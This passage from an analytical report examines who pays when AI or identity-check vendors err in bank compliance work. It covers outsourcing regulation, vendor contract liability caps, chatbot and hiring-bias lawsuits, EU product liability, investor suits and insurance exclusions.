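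DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience, covers contracts for IT services generally, so it applies even if a bank's use of a language model over the internet counts as buying a tool rather than outsourcing a task. Under the European Union's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), firms with such contracts "remain fully responsible" for their duties under financial services law. Some IT providers have resisted DORA's audit clauses because they already fall under EU cybersecurity law. EIOPA, the EU's supervisor for insurers and pension funds, answered that a firm cannot delegate its responsibility and that other contract terms may not limit its audit rights. Similarly, a bank that relies on another bank's customer checks keeps the "ultimate responsibility" for them, according to the European Union (2024).

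In Britain, a firm "cannot contract out its regulatory obligations", according to the FCA's *SYSC 13.9 Outsourcing*. The FCA's *SYSC 8.1 General outsourcing requirements* adds conditions for banks and many investment firms that outsource critical functions. These firms must be able to end the contract immediately if their clients' interests require it, and must keep enough expertise to supervise the provider. The FCA must have access to the provider's data and premises.

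Standard vendor contracts can fall short of these conditions. The terms of Jumio (2025) and Veriff, which both sell identity checks, let a customer end the agreement early only if the vendor becomes insolvent or commits a serious breach, usually after 30 days' notice. Jumio also promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to cooperate with a regulator's audit, at the customer's expense. A British bank that outsourced a critical function to either company would have to negotiate different terms.

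### What the supplier will refund

Language model companies limit their liability in much the same way as identity vendors do. The table compares Jumio's and Veriff's standard terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement.

| Supplier | Most it will pay in damages | Main exceptions to the limit | Accuracy of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumio | 12 months' fees | None | Customer solely responsible |
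| Veriff | 12 months' fees | Indemnities | No promise; customer relies on results at its own risk |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | Indemnities | No promise; customer must evaluate outputs |
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | No promise; customer must evaluate outputs |

In the example, the bank could recover at most one year of the vendor's fees, which is $200,000 (0.4 percent) of its $50 million loss.

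Even the $200,000 is doubtful, because all four contracts exclude indirect or consequential losses. A vendor would argue that a fine is such a loss, since it results from the bank's legal duties and not directly from the software.

The timing of a fault can lower the limit further. OpenAI limits its liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before "the event giving rise to liability". If a fault has been present since launch, like Starling's wrong sanctions setting, a customer that pays by use may have paid almost nothing before that event. The customer could argue that each wrong file is a new event, but it could still recover at most one year's fees for a fault that lasted five years.

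If Jumio's service fails to meet its own documentation, the customer's only remedy is for Jumio to try to redo the work within 30 days, which doesn't cover a fine. Veriff's customers can only terminate the contract and get a refund for unused checks. ZipID, a small vendor that serves employers, explicitly excludes liability for false positives, false negatives, fines and penalties in its *Limitation on Liability for Identity Analysis Outputs*.

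Model suppliers accept one large risk without a limit. If someone sues a customer because a model's output infringes a copyright or patent, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, include a similar promise. The suppliers offer no such protection if a model fails to identify a beneficial owner. They have a commercial reason to cover infringement, because customers might avoid their products if they feared copyright suits.

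These are standard terms, and a large bank can often negotiate better ones. A customer with political influence may also get money back without a lawsuit. Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government after press reports.

### Customers who relied on the software

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a wrong answer from a chatbot. Jake Moffatt bought tickets in November 2022 after a grandmother died. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on the site explained.

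Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had carelessly given false information that a customer reasonably relied on. The tribunal saw no reason why passengers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

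The decision does not bind other courts, but the same reasoning could apply to a bank whose chatbot assures a customer that their documents are sufficient before the bank freezes the account for lack of documents. This reasoning helps few victims of compliance errors, because most never received a statement they could rely on. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, while an importer whose payments stop because of a false alert has nothing similar. An American bank may also be shielded from the importer's suit.

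*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people can sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated against him. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. A tool that only applied an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet might, would not make its vendor an agent. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim.

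In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, a California company, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge replied that this position would subject Workday to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated.

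If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor whose software rejects a bank's applicants would be more exposed to liability than one whose software gives the bank a score to interpret. That would encourage vendors to sell scores instead of decisions. But the theory relies on employment laws that cover an employer's agents, and a rejected bank customer would need a similar law to use it against a vendor.

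If someone sues a vendor and wins, the bank might have to pay. Under Jumio's terms, the customer must defend Jumio against most third-party claims over losses from using the service and pay any judgment. The 12-month limit protects only Jumio, so the customer's liability is uncapped. Veriff's customers take on less liability. They must cover claims that they used the service unlawfully, for example by collecting biometric data without consent, except where Veriff was negligent.

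The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already makes one kind of vendor, the credit bureau, pay for errors. Ramirez used it to sue TransUnion over the warning the bureau sold to the car dealer. Jumio says in its terms that it is not a consumer reporting agency, the Act's name for a company like TransUnion, and bars customers from using its data for any purpose the Act covers.

### What the new European product rules leave out

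The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for harm caused by defective products, and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, so a clause capping it at 12 months' fees would not apply.

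A bank cannot use the Directive to recover a fine, because only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses. An insurer that has compensated a victim can bring that victim's claim. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for their work.

The Directive does not create liability for pure financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves, which excludes most compliance errors. Someone who loses a house purchase because software confused two names would have no claim under it. Someone who became clinically depressed after a wrongful account closure might, but only if the software was defective and caused the illness. A customer would have a clearer claim if an identity app wiped the private photographs on their phone.

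Data protection law is more useful to these customers, because the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of its rules. They may also be able to claim from the vendor. Jumio's terms, for example, describe it as an independent "controller", a company that is itself legally responsible for the personal data it handles. But the customer must prove that the rules were broken, and an honest mistake in matching two names does not necessarily break them.

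The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Investors who want the loss back

The bank's shareholders bear the costs it cannot pass on. In November 2026, investors filed a class action against Bank of America over its anti-money-laundering failures. The suit covers people who bought the bank's common stock or one series of its preferred shares between 20 January 2022 and 13 October 2026, the day the Treasury announced the penalties (Romero, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Bank of America buried $5B in suspicious transactions*).

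The next day the common stock fell $2.57, or 4.7 percent, to $51.39. The penalties cost the bank 17 cents a share, which implies about 7 billion shares, so its market value fell by roughly $18 billion. That is about 15 times the penalties, although other news may also have moved the price that day. According to the complaint, J.P. Morgan analysts wrote that the action was more punitive because regulators thought the bank had made too little progress.

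The investors' case depends on what the bank told them. The bank said in its 2024 annual report that it had "already completed significant steps" towards satisfying the OCC's order and did not expect a material financial impact. The OCC later found that many significant steps were incomplete, but the bank's statement about completed steps could still be true, since it may have finished some and not others. Its statement about the financial impact looks harder to defend, but the investors would have to show that it was misleading when the bank made it, and that the bank knew this or was reckless. No court has ruled on the claims.

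If the bank settles, much of the money will come from its current shareholders, many of whom are also members of the class. Directors' and officers' insurance often covers part of such settlements. Merrill agreed in its SEC settlement not to seek a reduction in investors' damages because of its $7.5 million penalty.

### What insurers cover

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion article in American Banker, warns that the insurance that banks expected to cover AI liability may no longer exist. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article also cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that the number of American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025.

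The warning is partly misplaced for compliance work, because Verisk's exclusions apply to commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and certain harms such as defamation. A bank that missed a beneficial owner would not have had much cover under such a policy anyway. Exclusions in professional liability and directors' and officers' policies matter more. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for those policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Since most large banks now use some AI in their monitoring, such an exclusion could give an insurer grounds to refuse to cover a claim like the one against Bank of America.

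Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer assesses the tool first, and the policy pays out if the tool's performance later deteriorates.

Such a policy covers a general decline in accuracy better than it covers the faults that bring the largest fines. Suppose a tool gets 97 percent of files right, and its policy pays if accuracy falls below 95 percent. A new fault then makes the tool get every file wrong for 1 percent of customers. Out of 100,000 files, the fault adds nearly 1,000 errors, but accuracy falls only to about 96 percent, so the policy pays nothing. A policy with a separate threshold for each kind of customer would protect a bank better,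 though agreeing on the thresholds would take far more test files.

Firms usually cannot insure the fine itself. The FCA forbids firms from insuring against its penalties. In the United States, coverage varies by state and policy, but many policies exclude fines, and some courts refuse to enforce cover for penalties meant to punish. When the SEC settles a case in court, its standard terms bar the defendant from accepting reimbursement of the penalty from any source, including insurance. That would prevent the defendant from passing the penalty on to a vendor, even under a contract that doesn't cap the vendor's liability.

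In the example, an insurer might at best pay the $3 million for lawyers and the $2 million for customers' claims. If the vendor also paid its full $200,000, the bank would still bear $44.8 million, or 90 percent of the loss.

### Whether vendors should bear more

The strongest reason to make vendors pay more is that they may be able to prevent a shared fault much more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose the vendor in the example has 100 similar banks as customers, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that costs every bank $50 million. A test that costs $1 million a year would prevent the fault. Without the test, the expected loss is $500,000 a year for each bank and $50 million a year in total.

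No single bank would pay $1 million for that test to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. The banks could split the cost, but they are competitors and may not know who the vendor's other customers are. The vendor could easily run the test, but its liability is limited to $200,000 per bank, so the test would reduce its expected payments by only $200,000 a year. It might still run the test to protect its reputation, since a fault on this scale could drive away customers who bring in $20 million a year. But if the fault emerged slowly, one fine at a time, perhaps few of them would leave.

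Vendors reply that the harm depends on how the customer uses the software. A bank, for example, chooses the threshold, supplies the data and decides how much its staff review. A language model's supplier may charge the same few cents for a call that drafts a marketing email as for one that clears a sanctions alert, and it often doesn't know which is which. If it were liable for every fine, it would have to charge all its customers more or forbid compliance work.

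Most of the cases above support the vendors on this point. The faults at Commonwealth Bank, Starling and UBS came from the firms' own settings, searches and data feeds, so stricter vendor liability would have changed little. Bank of America's out-of-date sanctions list is a partial exception, because a vendor made the mistake, though the bank was slow to notice it.

Full liability would also bankrupt a vendor if a fault affected all 100 banks at once, because they would lose $5 billion, 250 times the vendor's annual revenue from them. An insurer would be reluctant to cover so many losses from one cause. Supervisors have a further reason to keep the duty on banks, since a bank that could pass on its fines would have less incentive to test what it buys.

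These arguments count against unlimited liability but not against a higher limit. In the example, a limit of five years' fees, or $1 million per bank, would raise the vendor's expected payments to $1 million a year, enough to make the test worthwhile. If the fault occurred, the vendor would owe at most $100 million, a large sum but one it could more plausibly insure. The contract could have the payments cover only repair costs, so the bank would still pay the fine.

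Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) discusses who should pay when an AI agent makes a fraudulent payment. It suggests British rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, as a possible template. The sender's payment firm must reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm then bears half the cost. Regulators can impose this split because both firms are regulated, but they have no similar power over an ordinary software developer. Freshfields therefore suggests that financial firms negotiate risk-sharing contracts with agent developers.

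The British Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, as Freshfields notes. Financial regulators would directly oversee an AI provider designated this way. The regime concerns the resilience of the provider's services, so it would not make the provider share a bank's fine for missed alerts.
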